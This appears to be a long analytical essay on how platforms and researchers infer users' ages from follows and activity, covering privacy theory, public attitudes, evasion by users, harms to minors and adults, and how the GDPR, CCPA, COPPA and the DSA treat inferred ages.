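If a 13-year-old deletes every mention of her age while similar users keep theirs, the model's estimate of her age will barely change. About 25 per cent of the 20,851 labelled 12- and 13-year-olds followed Justin Bieber, and removing one of those followers from the data changes that figure by about 0.004 of a percentage point. Philosophers call this a privacy dependency. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, uses the term for cases in which what people share about themselves helps others learn personal things about someone else.

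If all the labelled 12- and 13-year-olds deleted their ages, the model would have no training examples for that age band. Refusing consent can therefore work for a group even when it does nothing for a member who refuses alone, but 20,851 children who don't know one another have no practical way to coordinate.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), by Bun, Desfontaines and eight other privacy researchers, argues that such inferences do not violate privacy at all. It gives the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. The paper argues that those studies didn't violate his privacy, and that to say they did would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". It was written to defend the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, a technique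 that limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person whose data went into them. It does not respond to Barocas and Nissenbaum, but its reasoning applies to the 13-year-old. The model reaches the same conclusion with or without her data, so on this view it has learned a fact about Bieber's followers and not about her.

This is a good defence of finding the pattern but a weaker one of applying it to her, because a platform that restricts her account is no longer studying Bieber's followers. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues also assume that somebody already knows Mr S smokes, and whether they should know that is a separate privacy question. Barocas and Nissenbaum, who don't conclude that consent is useless, point to medicine, where a review board must approve a study before anyone asks a patient to sign a form. For age inference, the equivalent would be for someone other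 than the platform to judge whether the inference is acceptable before users see any terms.

### Mühlhoff's predictive privacy

By Mühlhoff's definition, somebody violates a person's predictive privacy if they use many other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, against the person's will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. A later article also titled *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) lists age among the traits that companies can predict in this way.

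Mühlhoff's definition covers a system that calculates a user's age band, acts on it and immediately deletes it. For example, a video site might run its model whenever someone presses play, block the video if the result is "under 18", and then erase the result. No employee sees the band and no database contains it, so it can't be leaked or sold. Philosophers who think that privacy is lost only when somebody accesses personal information would probably find no violation. Mühlhoff would find one if the user hadn't agreed to the prediction or didn't know about it, because his definition depends on how the system treats people and doesn't require anyone to learn anything about them.

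Deleting the age band after use improves privacy because it avoids permanent records and searchable lists, but risks remain. The site must keep the user's viewing history to calculate the band again, and anyone who obtains that history can repeat the calculation. How the site treats a user can also reveal their age band. For example, if a service blocks strangers from messaging teenagers, a stranger whose message fails may be able to guess why. Deletion also leaves an adult who wants to dispute a wrong result with no record of it.

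Mainz's principle is the main challenge to Mühlhoff, because it allows any inference from legitimately obtained information, including one based on data about millions of other people. Mainz could still condemn what a company does with the result, such as locking an adult out, but he would not call the inference itself a violation of privacy. In the video site's case, the two may disagree mainly about whether to call the wrong a violation of privacy, and less about whether the user has a complaint.

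Mühlhoff's theory also places too heavy a duty on ordinary users, who must all ensure that the data they submit to platforms doesn't lead to the harmful treatment of others. A 22-year-old who puts their age in their profile can't tell whether it will contribute to a model used to protect children or one used to find them. It seems more reasonable to place the duty on the companies that build and use the models.

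### Solow-Niederman's inference economy

Solow-Niederman (2022) similarly argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that privacy law mostly gives people control over their own data, but people can't tell which data to guard because machine learning can be used to draw conclusions from data that look irrelevant. Solow-Niederman describes a triangle of people, the organisations that collect their data and the organisations that process the data to draw inferences. In the Twitter study, Twitter collected the data and the researchers processed it, but users dealt only with Twitter. Rules that cover only the relationship between users and the company they signed up with don't cover the processor's relationship with either of them. Solow-Niederman therefore proposes regulating the relationships between organisations as well.

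In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* (2021), the legal scholar Paul Ohm praises Solow-Niederman's article but says it leaves to later work some of the hard questions about how to separate inference that is harmful from inference that is science. A model that infers age from the accounts people follow could help a researcher study who uses Twitter, but it could also help someone find children. Ohm had faced a similar criticism a decade earlier, after suggesting that governments might one day regulate inferences. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) objected that no clear legal standard could separate permitted inferences from forbidden ones, and that such rules could conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

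Aggarwal (2024), responding to Cofone's book, suggests regulating harmful uses of data instead of inferences themselves. Restricting inferences protects people from some harms but also deprives them of unforeseeable benefits. A rule about uses might let a company estimate age bands freely but forbid it to sell lists of likely children. Regulators would not have to define a harmful inference, and the rule would not restrict most research. Its weakness is that it applies only once data is misused, and a thief can steal a list before then. Aggarwal accepts that the approach may suit some industries better than others, and children's ages are a good candidate for an exception.

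### What people say about activity profiling

*Age Assurance Consumer Research* (2024), which the Australian government commissioned from the Social Research Centre, gives some indication of how many people would consent to having their age inferred. In October 2024, the centre asked 3,140 adults what types of personal data they would feel comfortable sharing to check their age online, and let them choose several. About 16 per cent said they would be comfortable with activity profiling.

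| Type of data or check | Adults comfortable, % |
|---|---|
| ID cards | 67.3 |
| Digital codes that share age securely | 50.5 |
| Face scans or voice recognition | 37.7 |
| Phone records | 17.1 |
| Technology that tracks online activity to guess age | 16.4 |
| Credit card | 16.3 |
| Bank details | 7.9 |

Lueks and colleagues infer from the 16 per cent that the other 84 per cent were uneasy or opposed. The survey doesn't support that, because indifferent or unsure respondents could also have left the option unselected, and almost 4 per cent of respondents didn't know or refused to answer.

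They also report that adults and teenagers consistently rated activity profiling the least acceptable method. That ranking comes from a separate online discussion among 300 of the survey's participants, all aged 18 or over, who compared only three technologies. The youngest of them often liked face or voice checks even less. Participants doubted that profiling would be accurate, worried that it would build up a picture of a person's identity, and considered it a breach of privacy in itself. The survey included questions about age checks for 13- to 17-year-olds, but the published answers cover personal questions, ID and face scans, not activity tracking, so they provide little evidence of how the minors these systems try to identify feel about them.

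Answers also depend on the question asked. In another exercise, the online group was less comfortable providing identity documents than consenting to AI estimation, although ID cards came first in the main survey. The low figure for profiling is good evidence that few Australians actively welcome it, but it does not precisely measure how many would refuse it.

These attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. In the same survey, 47 per cent of adults had no trust at all in online platforms to store their personal information securely, yet 86 per cent had used social media in the past year, so at least 33 per cent had used it despite having no such trust. About 80 per cent said age checks would make no difference to their use of a website or make them more likely to use it.

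Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll with a gap in the other direction. Large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37 per cent said they would show proof of age for social media and 19 per cent for a dating app. These are still stated intentions, and actual behaviour is especially hard to interpret for age inference because users don't have to do anything. Someone who keeps watching YouTube may accept the model, dislike it or never have heard of it, whereas refusing to upload a passport is a visible refusal.

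### Hiding follows, adding decoys and opting out

Users who don't want to rely on a company's restraint can try to make their data less useful for inferring age. Setting an account to private may hide whom it follows from outsiders, but the platform still has the full list. Outsiders may also be able to recover part of that list from other people's pages, as Dey and colleagues did with hidden Facebook friend lists.

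Hiding only some follows is unlikely to help much. In the tests by Culotta and colleagues, ten follows were nearly as informative as 200, so a user would have to hide nearly everything. Users would also find it hard to tell which follows matter most. Hiding @williamockam's follow of Walt Disney World would lower the estimated chance that the user is under 18 from 22 to 16 per cent. Hiding the follow of HorrorNightsORL, the Halloween event, would instead raise it to 47 per cent, which few people would guess.

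Decoy follows have the same problem in reverse. The most effective decoys are accounts popular with people slightly older or younger than the user. A 17-year-old with @williamockam's other seven follows could bring that 47 per cent back down to 22 by adding HorrorNightsORL. A golf channel would probably achieve much less, although its followers are older, because the other follows already almost rule out an age over 65, and golf channels have similar numbers of followers at each age from 17 to 20.

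Decoys also have to outweigh all the genuine evidence. Suppose a teenager follows 30 accounts, each of which multiplies the odds of being a minor by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 190,000, and cancelling that out would take 18 decoys that each halve the odds. These figures come from a simple model that treats every follow as independent. A platform that also records what people watch could detect that a user never watches the golf videos. Lueks and colleagues similarly consider inference hard to evade because it draws on an account's entire history.

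Decoys can backfire on adults too. The Minecraft player AntVenom has 89 per cent of his weight on under-18s. If that weight is spread evenly across the bands on each side of 18, adding him as a decoy raises the estimated chance that an adult with no other listed follows is a minor from 8 per cent to about 50 per cent. On a service that restricts suspected teenagers, that adult would then have to prove the age they were trying to hide. Minors who want to avoid the restrictions have the most to gain from looking older, so a platform has good reason to treat decoys as cheating.

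Privacy tools may not help much either, since Tschantz and colleagues found no significant link between using them and the accuracy of Google's inferences. Formal opt-outs are also limited. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* points out that a right to see, correct or delete data doesn't stop a model from inferring the same thing again. ChatGPT users can stop age prediction on their accounts by verifying their age, but that means handing over information they may have wanted to withhold.

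## How inferred ages can be used against minors and adults

Users can do little to stop others from inferring their age, so the harm depends largely on how others use the inference. Advertisers, stalkers and fraudsters want it to be right, and a wrong guess mostly wastes their effort. They can tolerate far more mistakes than a platform deciding whether to close an account, because they only need a list that includes enough of their targets. Wrong inferences do more harm when a platform or a state agency acts on them.

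The evidence is strongest for advertising. For fraud and state surveillance, there are mainly warnings.

### Sorting teenagers by interest

Williams, McIntosh and Farthing (2021) tested what Facebook would sell to an advertiser who wanted to reach Australian teenagers. Their report for the campaign group Reset Australia, *Profiling Children for Advertising*, found that Facebook's advertising tool offered an audience of 740,000 users aged 13 to 17. Advertisers could narrow that audience by interests that Facebook had inferred from what users liked, shared and viewed.

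| Inferred interest | Users aged 13 to 17 | Estimated cost of reaching 1,000, Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food | 140,000 | 1.18 |
| Alcohol | 52,000 | 3.03 |
| Weight loss | 21,000 | 9.09 |
| Gambling | 14,000 | 11.24 |
| Extreme weight loss | 3,600 | 38.46 |
| Online dating | 3,300 | 55.56 |

The researchers gave the tool a budget of 100 Australian dollars and noted its estimate of how many people that would reach. The estimate was between half and three quarters of every group in the table, so the cost per thousand mostly reflects the size of the group. The prices therefore probably don't show that Facebook charged more for the most vulnerable groups.

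Facebook also approved test adverts including one that promoted an ideal body to teenagers interested in extreme weight loss and another that invited single girls interested in online dating to chat with wealthy men. The researchers never ran the adverts, so a later check might have stopped them, although Facebook rejected some others at the approval stage.

Users supplied their own ages in this test, and Facebook inferred only their interests. Age inference could extend such targeting to teenagers who gave a false birth date.

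Anyone who responds to an advert shown only to 16- and 17-year-olds reveals their probable age to the advertiser, even though advertisers don't receive a list of the people they target. Williams and colleagues used Facebook's advertising tools in this way to recruit 400 people of that age for a survey. About two thirds of them disapproved of profiling for advertising or had concerns about it, though people who choose to answer such a survey may care more about profiling than most.

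### What the companies changed

Facebook announced in July 2021 that advertisers could no longer target under-18s by interest. Google banned targeting them by age, gender or interests that August (Gurman, 2021, *Google limits ad targeting for users under 18*). According to Google's *Ad protections for children and teens*, it also restricts adverts on subjects such as cosmetics and romance for children below the age of digital consent.

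Ho and Farthing (2021) argued in *How Facebook still targets surveillance ads to teens* that Facebook's change did much less than it seemed to. In Reset Australia's *Facebook still misusing young people's data*, Farthing gave the example of an energy drinks company that wants to reach stressed students. The company could no longer ask Facebook to target them, but Facebook's software could still find the teenagers most likely to respond. The researchers' evidence was that Facebook still collected data about teenagers' activity on other sites and apps. According to Next TV's *Groups Say Facebook Continues Teen-Targeted Ads*, a Facebook spokesman replied that data appearing in Facebook's transparency tools was not automatically used for adverts.

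That reply is partly fair, since collecting data doesn't prove that a company uses it to choose adverts. But Meta promised in *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023) that the posts and pages teenagers had liked on its apps would no longer influence the adverts they saw, which suggests that those likes had influenced adverts until then. From February 2023, advertisers could select teenagers only by age and location.

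Commercial posts can also reach minors without anyone buying an advert from the platform. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok test accounts for ten days. Each pair had one account presented as a minor's and one as an adult's, with the same interests. Software classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos shown to the accounts as commercial.

Adverts bought from TikTok showed no sign of matching the minors' interests. Posts by brands and paid influencers did match them, five to eight times more strongly than bought adverts matched the adults' interests. The match was strongest when the post didn't disclose its commercial purpose. TikTok's feed also selects ordinary videos by interest, so a minor who watches make-up videos may get make-up promotions without anyone targeting minors. The sample was also small, at three pairs.

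All these protections depend on the platform knowing that a user is a minor. If it mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets the personalised adverts meant for adults, while an adult mistaken for a minor gets less personalised advertising, which many adults would welcome.

### The 2017 document on teenagers' emotions

In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential document by two Facebook executives. According to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017), the document explained how monitoring posts, comments and interactions could show when people felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Williams and colleagues say it covered teenagers as young as 14.

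Facebook called the story misleading in its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. It also said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves and was never used to target adverts. But Facebook admitted the work had bypassed its process for reviewing research.

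Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, disputed this account in testimony to US senators, which Bellens (2025) covered in *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said Meta systematically identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. Meta denied her allegations.

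Both sides accept that Facebook analysed users' emotions for marketers, but disagree about whether it sold adverts on that basis. Wynn-Williams worked closely with senior executives, so her testimony carries some weight. The documents she cites include a 2016 guide to appealing to people's emotions and a patent application on inferring personality traits such as emotional stability, but neither shows that an advertiser bought access to unhappy teenagers.

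### Reaching teenagers through an "unknown" age group

*Google and Meta accused of 'secret deal' to target teens with ads* (Lewis, 2024) describes a *Financial Times* investigation that reported a gap in Google's 2021 ban. Meta wanted to advertise Instagram to 13- to 17-year-olds on YouTube. The campaign targeted users whose age Google's advertising system listed as "unknown", a group that Google reportedly knew was skewed towards under-18s.

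Spark Foundry, an advertising agency acting for Meta, started the project in 2023. It worked with Meta and Google on a pilot from February to April 2024 and a US trial in May. The companies planned to expand the campaign to other countries and other Meta apps, but they reportedly dropped the project after the newspaper contacted Google and Google investigated.

A group of users with no recorded age can contain a high share of minors if the company has already sorted many adults into age bands, even if it has labelled no one as a minor. Suppose 800 of a service's 10,000 users are minors, and the company has put 80 per cent of the adults, but none of the minors, into adult age bands. The "unknown" group then contains 1,840 adults and 800 minors, so minors make up about 30 per cent of it, compared with 8 per cent of all users.

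Google replied that its safeguards had worked and that the group also included signed-out users and people who had turned off personalisation. Even if that is true, it may not answer the complaint, because a group with many adults can still help an advertiser reach teenagers. Google also said it would remind sales staff not to help advertisers get around its policies. Meta pointed out that the "unknown" option was open to every advertiser and said it did not use teenagers' interests to target them on other platforms.

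The problem may have gone beyond one campaign. Search Engine Land's *Google encouraged advertisers to target teens on YouTube* describes a later report that Google sales representatives had suggested the "unknown" group to several other ad buyers.

### Finding schoolchildren

An advertiser can reach teenagers without knowing who they are, but a stalker needs to identify a particular child. In *The High-School Profiling Attack*, Dey, Ding and Ross studied whether a stranger could identify particular children on Facebook. Facebook barred young children, left minors out of searches by school or city, and showed strangers only minimal information about users registered as minors.

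Keith Ross's experiments showed that an outsider with no Facebook friends at a target school could identify its students, according to Technoverse Blog's *Interview with NYU-Poly's Professor Keith Ross* (2013). IGERT's *Profiling High-School Students with Facebook* explains that the attacker would need only modest computing resources to build extensive profiles.

Dey and colleagues claim that laws meant to protect children's privacy can put it at greater risk. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 led many services to set a minimum age of 13, which gives younger children a reason to lie. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13, the platform will list them as 18 when they are 15. It will then stop treating them as a minor three years early, and strangers may be able to see more of their profile. Classmates who gave their true ages can also become easier to find, because the child's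 friend list may include them.

This is a good argument that false birth dates expose children, but a weaker one against age limits. Without a minimum age, some children would still claim to be adults to get adult features, and more young children might join. A platform can also reduce the danger by inferring ages itself. If Instagram correctly identifies a 15-year-old whose account says 18 and moves them into a Teen Account, the child regains private settings.

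Platforms have reduced some of this exposure since 2013. Meta told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Facebook now gives new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries, more private default settings. It announced a similar change for Instagram in July 2021. However, defaults based on stated age don't protect children who register as adults, the case that most concerned Dey and colleagues.

Their study demonstrated what a stranger could do. It did not measure how often stalkers or abusers use such methods.

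### When a restriction reveals a minor

A visible restriction reveals less about a user's age to strangers when more adults also have it. Suppose 8 per cent of users are minors, and a restriction is visible on 90 per cent of minors' accounts and 10 per cent of adults' accounts. An account with that restriction then has a 44 per cent chance of belonging to a minor. A stranger doesn't need a model or the account's follow list to use this signal, because the platform has already inferred the user's age and shows the resulting restriction.

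Strangers can get clues to a user's age from restrictions on how other people can contact the user, but not from restrictions that change only what the user sees, such as hidden like counts. Neither kind would indicate age if adults had it as often as minors, so giving everyone private settings would hide minors better than giving them only to minors.

Meta's 2026 settlement with US states may add some adults to the restricted group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, points out that Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within two weeks, whatever age they state. However, the settlement specifies separate protections for users who say they are adults. If more adults share the visible restrictions, those restrictions reveal less about any one user.

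A correct inference can also expose a teenager to someone they know. Under the settlement, teenagers can loosen many restrictions only by linking their account to a parent's. The parent then sees the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of anyone who messages the teenager, and gets an alert about repeated searches related to suicide or self-harm. This could help a caring parent step in. EFF objects that Meta has no good way to confirm that the linked adult is a parent, and that the arrangement is unsuitable for a teenager whose relationship with their parent is unsafe.

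### Fraud against older people

In 2016, Zhang, Hu and colleagues warned in *Your Age Is No Secret* that age inference could help fraudsters target elderly people with phishing messages, which trick recipients into revealing passwords or bank details. They did not describe a case in which this had happened.

One method for inferring Twitter users' ages would probably be poor at finding pensioners. Researchers labelled 54,879 users with ages taken from public birthday greetings, such as a friend's tweet wishing somebody a happy 24th birthday. The method was up to 81 per cent accurate, but 88 per cent of the labelled users were under 24, so the overall accuracy is little guide to how well it would identify pensioners.

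Chamberlain and colleagues had far more older users. Even so, if 4 per cent of users are 65 or over, as in their prior, their published scores suggest that only about one in seven to one in five of the people their model labels 65 or over would be that old. That is far too inaccurate for restricting accounts, but it might be good enough for a fraudster. Messaging a 50-year-old by mistake costs almost nothing, and many of the people wrongly labelled would be in their fifties and early sixties, who may also have savings.

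Inferring ages may still give fraudsters little that they don't already have. Many people mention in their Twitter profiles that they are retired or have grandchildren, so anyone could find them with a text search. A fraudster who gets an advert past a platform's checks can also use the platform's tools to direct it to an age group, without inferring anyone's age. Inference matters most for older people who have kept their age off their profiles, particularly those who rarely post.

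### What an age label adds for governments

An inferred age can help police or another agency when an account is anonymous or when they want to identify a group. For example, an agency could ask a platform for every account in one town that probably belongs to a teenager and follows a protest organiser. If the platform did not store inferred ages, the agency would have to obtain the users' data and infer their ages itself. An inferred age adds little to a police investigation of a named person, since official records usually give the exact birth date. If it contradicts the age stated on the account, however, it suggests that the user lied to the platform.

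The 2026 settlement will produce many such labels. Meta must delete most of the data it collects solely to check ages, but not the resulting classification of a user as a teenager or an adult, which it needs to apply the right settings. Meta also keeps the follows, likes and messages that are part of the account.

EFF objects that the 52 attorneys general who signed the settlement did not promise to refrain from using these data. On 26 August 2026, it warned that states could use them for other law enforcement purposes. EFF has not cited a case of an agency requesting an inferred age, and agencies can already seek more revealing material, such as messages. Still, a stored age label makes it much easier to search for people by age.

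Wrong labels can also make other people look suspicious. The settlement requires Meta to monitor teenagers' messages for contact from suspicious accounts. If Meta's system mistakes a 30-year-old woman for a teenager, a man her age who writes to her may look like an adult approaching a child. An investigator who sees only the label may not notice the mistake.

### Religion, politics and sexuality from the same data

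Function creep means using data or a system for purposes beyond the one that originally justified it. Age inference is especially open to this because the same behaviour can be used to predict many other traits. Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook Likes to predict age, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religious and political views, and use of addictive substances. A platform that can infer age from likes already has the data to try predicting these other traits, and mainly needs some users whose religion or politics it knows to train a model.

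The Twitter age model shows how closely these traits are connected. Evangelists and a religious magazine were among its strongest markers for ages 45 to 64, and an adult film actress was among those for ages 25 to 34. Someone who sees which followed accounts led to a result of "45 to 54" may learn a good deal about the user's religion, though the age range alone reveals little about it.

A user who disputes an inferred age has good reason to ask what evidence the platform used, but a record of that evidence could be sensitive. The platform could reduce this risk by showing the explanation only to the user and then deleting it, or by excluding religious and sexual content from the model, though the model would lose some accuracy.

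Inferences about these traits can be wrong too. A person may follow an evangelist to criticise them, and following an adult film actress does not establish anyone's sexuality. In a country that punishes people for their religion or sexual orientation, a false inference could be as dangerous as a true one.

A platform that infers age for safety could also use the label for other purposes, such as marketing. The settlement forbids Meta to use the data it retains about under-13s for advertising or marketing, but the clause exempts the "teen or adult" result. Meta lets advertisers select teenagers by age, so a 15-year-old who had passed as an adult could join that audience once the safety system identified them as a teenager, unless Meta keeps its safety labels separate from its advertising system.

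## When the law treats an inferred age as personal data and as knowledge

An inferred age can create duties for the company that holds it. If it counts as the user's personal data, the user can ask to see it and challenge it. If it counts as knowledge that the user is a minor, the company may need a parent's consent or have to stop personalising adverts. A company that wants to avoid these duties can argue that the inferred age is only its own guess.

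### Inferred ages under the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A username can be enough to identify someone, so an age band stored against a Twitter account qualifies even if nobody knows the owner's real name. The user need not have supplied the age. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, and a model's estimate of someone's age is similar. An estimate for a whole audience normally falls outside the definition because it describes no individual.

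*Regulation (EU) 2016/679* defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, especially to analyse or predict things such as their interests, behaviour or location. These are only examples, so the definition can cover age even though it isn't listed. Working out an age from viewing history clearly fits the definition, but reading a birth date the user typed in does not, because it involves no evaluation.

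Article 15 of the GDPR lets a user request a copy of the data a company holds about them, including a stored age band. Article 21 gives them a right to object, which they can use to stop profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. That right is weaker against a platform that infers ages for safety. A platform that relies on "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data, can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the user's interests, and protecting children may well qualify. If a law requires the inference, the right to object doesn't apply.

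### What it means to correct a probability

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected, which is simple for a birth date. Suppose instead that a 30-year-old's record gives them a 70 per cent chance of being 15. If they asked for a correction, the company could reply that the record is accurate because the model did produce that figure. *Nowak* gives this reply some support, since the Court said that exam candidates can't use the right to replace wrong answers, which accurately record what they knew on the day.

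But the Court also said that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. An exam script is meant to show what a candidate knew at the time. A platform uses an age estimate to decide how to treat someone now, so a record that makes a 30-year-old look 15 is inaccurate.

Correcting an inferred age won't help for long if the model runs again the next day on the same viewing history. To make the correction last, the platform could store the confirmed age and stop the model from overriding it, as OpenAI does once a user has verified their age. If the viewing history is misleading, for example because a child watched cartoons on a parent's account, the platform could exclude those videos from the estimate.

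### When an age model uses sensitive data

The GDPR puts tighter limits on "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Age is not a special category, but the data used to infer it may fall into one.

Two rulings of the Court of Justice extend these limits to data that reveal such traits indirectly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people working for publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing the name of a person's partner counts as processing special-category data, because it can reveal the person's sexual orientation. In C-252/21 (2023), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it applied similar reasoning to records of the websites and apps people visit. The limits apply even if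 the information revealed is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the tighter limits cover the whole set.

The Twitter model treated following evangelists as evidence that a user was 45 to 64. Such a model could be processing data about religion under the Court's reasoning, even though it outputs only an age. Its operator would then need a special exception, such as the user's explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", but under the 2023 ruling, likes and shares qualify only if the user deliberately chose to show them to everyone. Neither case was about inferring age, so a court might still decide that their reasoning doesn't apply here.

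### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that inferences are "economy class" personal data, because people have less control over them in practice than over data they supply. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether its data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

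For inferred age, the reliability requirement would matter most. YouTube could easily explain why age is relevant to blocking an adult video, but it would also have to show how often its model is wrong, which platforms have mostly not done.

One objection to including age in the proposed right is that an adult can disprove an inferred age with a passport, whereas nobody can check a prediction that someone will default on a loan until it is too late. But the user then has to give up more data to correct the company's mistake. A more serious difficulty is the lack of a clear legal test, which was also an objection to Ohm's suggestion of regulating inferences. A court might have to decide, for example, whether a taste for cartoons is acceptable evidence that a user is a child.

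Companies could also object that detailed explanations would expose trade secrets and show minors how to avoid detection. Giving the details to a regulator in confidence would address most of that concern. Finally, the GDPR already requires companies to keep personal data accurate and process it fairly, so stricter enforcement might achieve much of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want without a new right.

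### Inferences under California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is more explicit than the GDPR because its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer. In their formal *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state's attorney general and a deputy (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that businesses must disclose these inferences on request, even those they generated internally.

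The CCPA gives people a right to the information a business has "collected". Bonta and Lee read this to include information collected *about* a consumer, not only *from* them, and so rejected the argument that inferences fall outside the right because a business makes them instead of collecting them.

The duty also applies when the inference comes from public records that the business needn't disclose. By the same reasoning, a marketing firm covered by the CCPA couldn't refuse to reveal an inferred age just because Twitter follows are public. However, the CCPA exempts non-profits and government bodies, so it would not apply to most university researchers.

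An inference falls outside the duty if the business doesn't use it to build a profile. Bonta and Lee give the example of a company that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. A platform that uses an age band once to block a video could draw only a weak comparison with this example, because the band predicts a characteristic of the user. But if the platform has deleted the band, it has nothing left to disclose.

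Users can't demand the algorithm, which may be a trade secret, so they can learn that a company has inferred they are 15 without learning why. Since 2023, Californians have also had the right to ask for inaccurate personal information to be corrected. The attorney general's opinion on the Act does not bind courts.

### Three standards of knowledge

Whether an age label is personal data and whether the company knows the user's age are separate questions. Three laws set different tests for knowledge and protect different age groups.

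Suppose a model gives a user a 70 per cent chance of being 15. The other 30 per cent also matters, and is split among ages 12 and under (5 per cent), 13 and 14 (10 per cent), 16 and 17 (10 per cent), and 18 and over (5 per cent).

| Law | Who is protected | What the company must know | Chance that this user is protected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | Under 13 | Actual knowledge | 5 |
| CCPA (California) | Under 16 | Actual knowledge, including wilful disregard of age | 85 |
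| Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) (EU) | Under 18 | Awareness "with reasonable certainty" | 95 |

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services directed to children and any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. The example user has a 5 per cent chance of being under 13 and is almost certainly outside the Act.

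A user with a 70 per cent chance of being 12 would be a harder case. Proving actual knowledge takes more than showing that a company should have known, but circumstantial evidence or wilful blindness can prove it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company that trusts its model could form that belief from a 70 per cent estimate, and cancelling a planned age check to avoid the answer could count as a deliberate step. Simply failing to investigate probably would not be enough.

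In California, a business needs permission to sell a user's data, or share it for targeted advertising, if it knows the user is under 16. Mahoney (2024) explained to the board of the state's privacy agency, in *Legislative Update and Authorization of CPPA Position on Pending Legislation*, that 13- to 15-year-olds give permission themselves and a parent gives it for younger children. A company that wilfully disregards a user's age counts as knowing it. If a model estimates an 85 per cent chance that a user is under 16 and the company shares the data anyway, it has arguably disregarded the user's age, even if it took no step to avoid learning more. Federal courts also accept wilful blindness as knowledge, so the difference in wording between the California and federal standards may matter less than California's higher age limit.

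Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. An estimated 95 per cent chance of being under 18 seems like reasonable certainty, provided the model isn't overconfident, as the Twitter model was. A regulator would need to check whether about 95 of every 100 users with this score are minors. The regulator could reasonably accept a lower probability here than under COPPA, because an adult misclassified as a minor loses only personalised adverts.

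None of these laws states a percentage, so companies and courts must decide how much probability amounts to knowledge.

### Advertising on one estimate and denying knowledge of it

A knowledge standard can reward a company for not checking whether its users are children. Mahoney's memo quotes Bonta as saying that California's rule gives businesses "an incentive to ignore signs that children are using their sites". A company that does check takes on extra duties and loses advertising income. A company profits most if it estimates ages well enough to sell adverts but claims that the same estimates are too uncertain to trigger a duty.

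The case that 29 states brought against Meta shows how a company's records can undermine that position. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Meta used "soft-matching" to predict that several accounts belonged to one person. If Meta had suspended a child's Facebook account because the child was under age, a match could show that the same child probably had an Instagram account. The states said Meta chose not to act on such matches. One internal document said it was "difficult to defend" using the matches for advertising but not for managing age. A 2020 memo said Meta had given under-13 enforcement a lower priority because having such knowledge put its compliance with COPPA at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing".

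Meta replied that a match is only a probability and that matching was 99 per cent accurate only in limited situations. Accounts that users had linked themselves could belong to a parent and a teenager. Meta made a similar argument about suspensions by staff who reviewed profiles, because it had told them to suspend an account if they were unsure.

Meta denied having actual knowledge that users were under 13 even when they changed their own birth dates to show it. An employee had reported that 70 per cent of such accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, with their owners trying to get incriminating accounts deleted. That is a good reason to doubt any one birth date, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Meta did not claim fraud explained every case.

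The judge left all these disputes for trial. If she had accepted that a probability can never be knowledge, Meta could have won the point about matched accounts without a trial. But the parties announced a settlement eight days after the trial began (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026), which left the question open.

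She did reject Meta's argument that COPPA did not cover data it had collected before learning that a user was a child. This matters more for age inference because a model can infer an age only from data the platform already has, so on Meta's reading an inferred age could never have brought the data behind it under the Act. The judge called Meta's position untenable, because a company must collect some data before it can find out that a user is a child.

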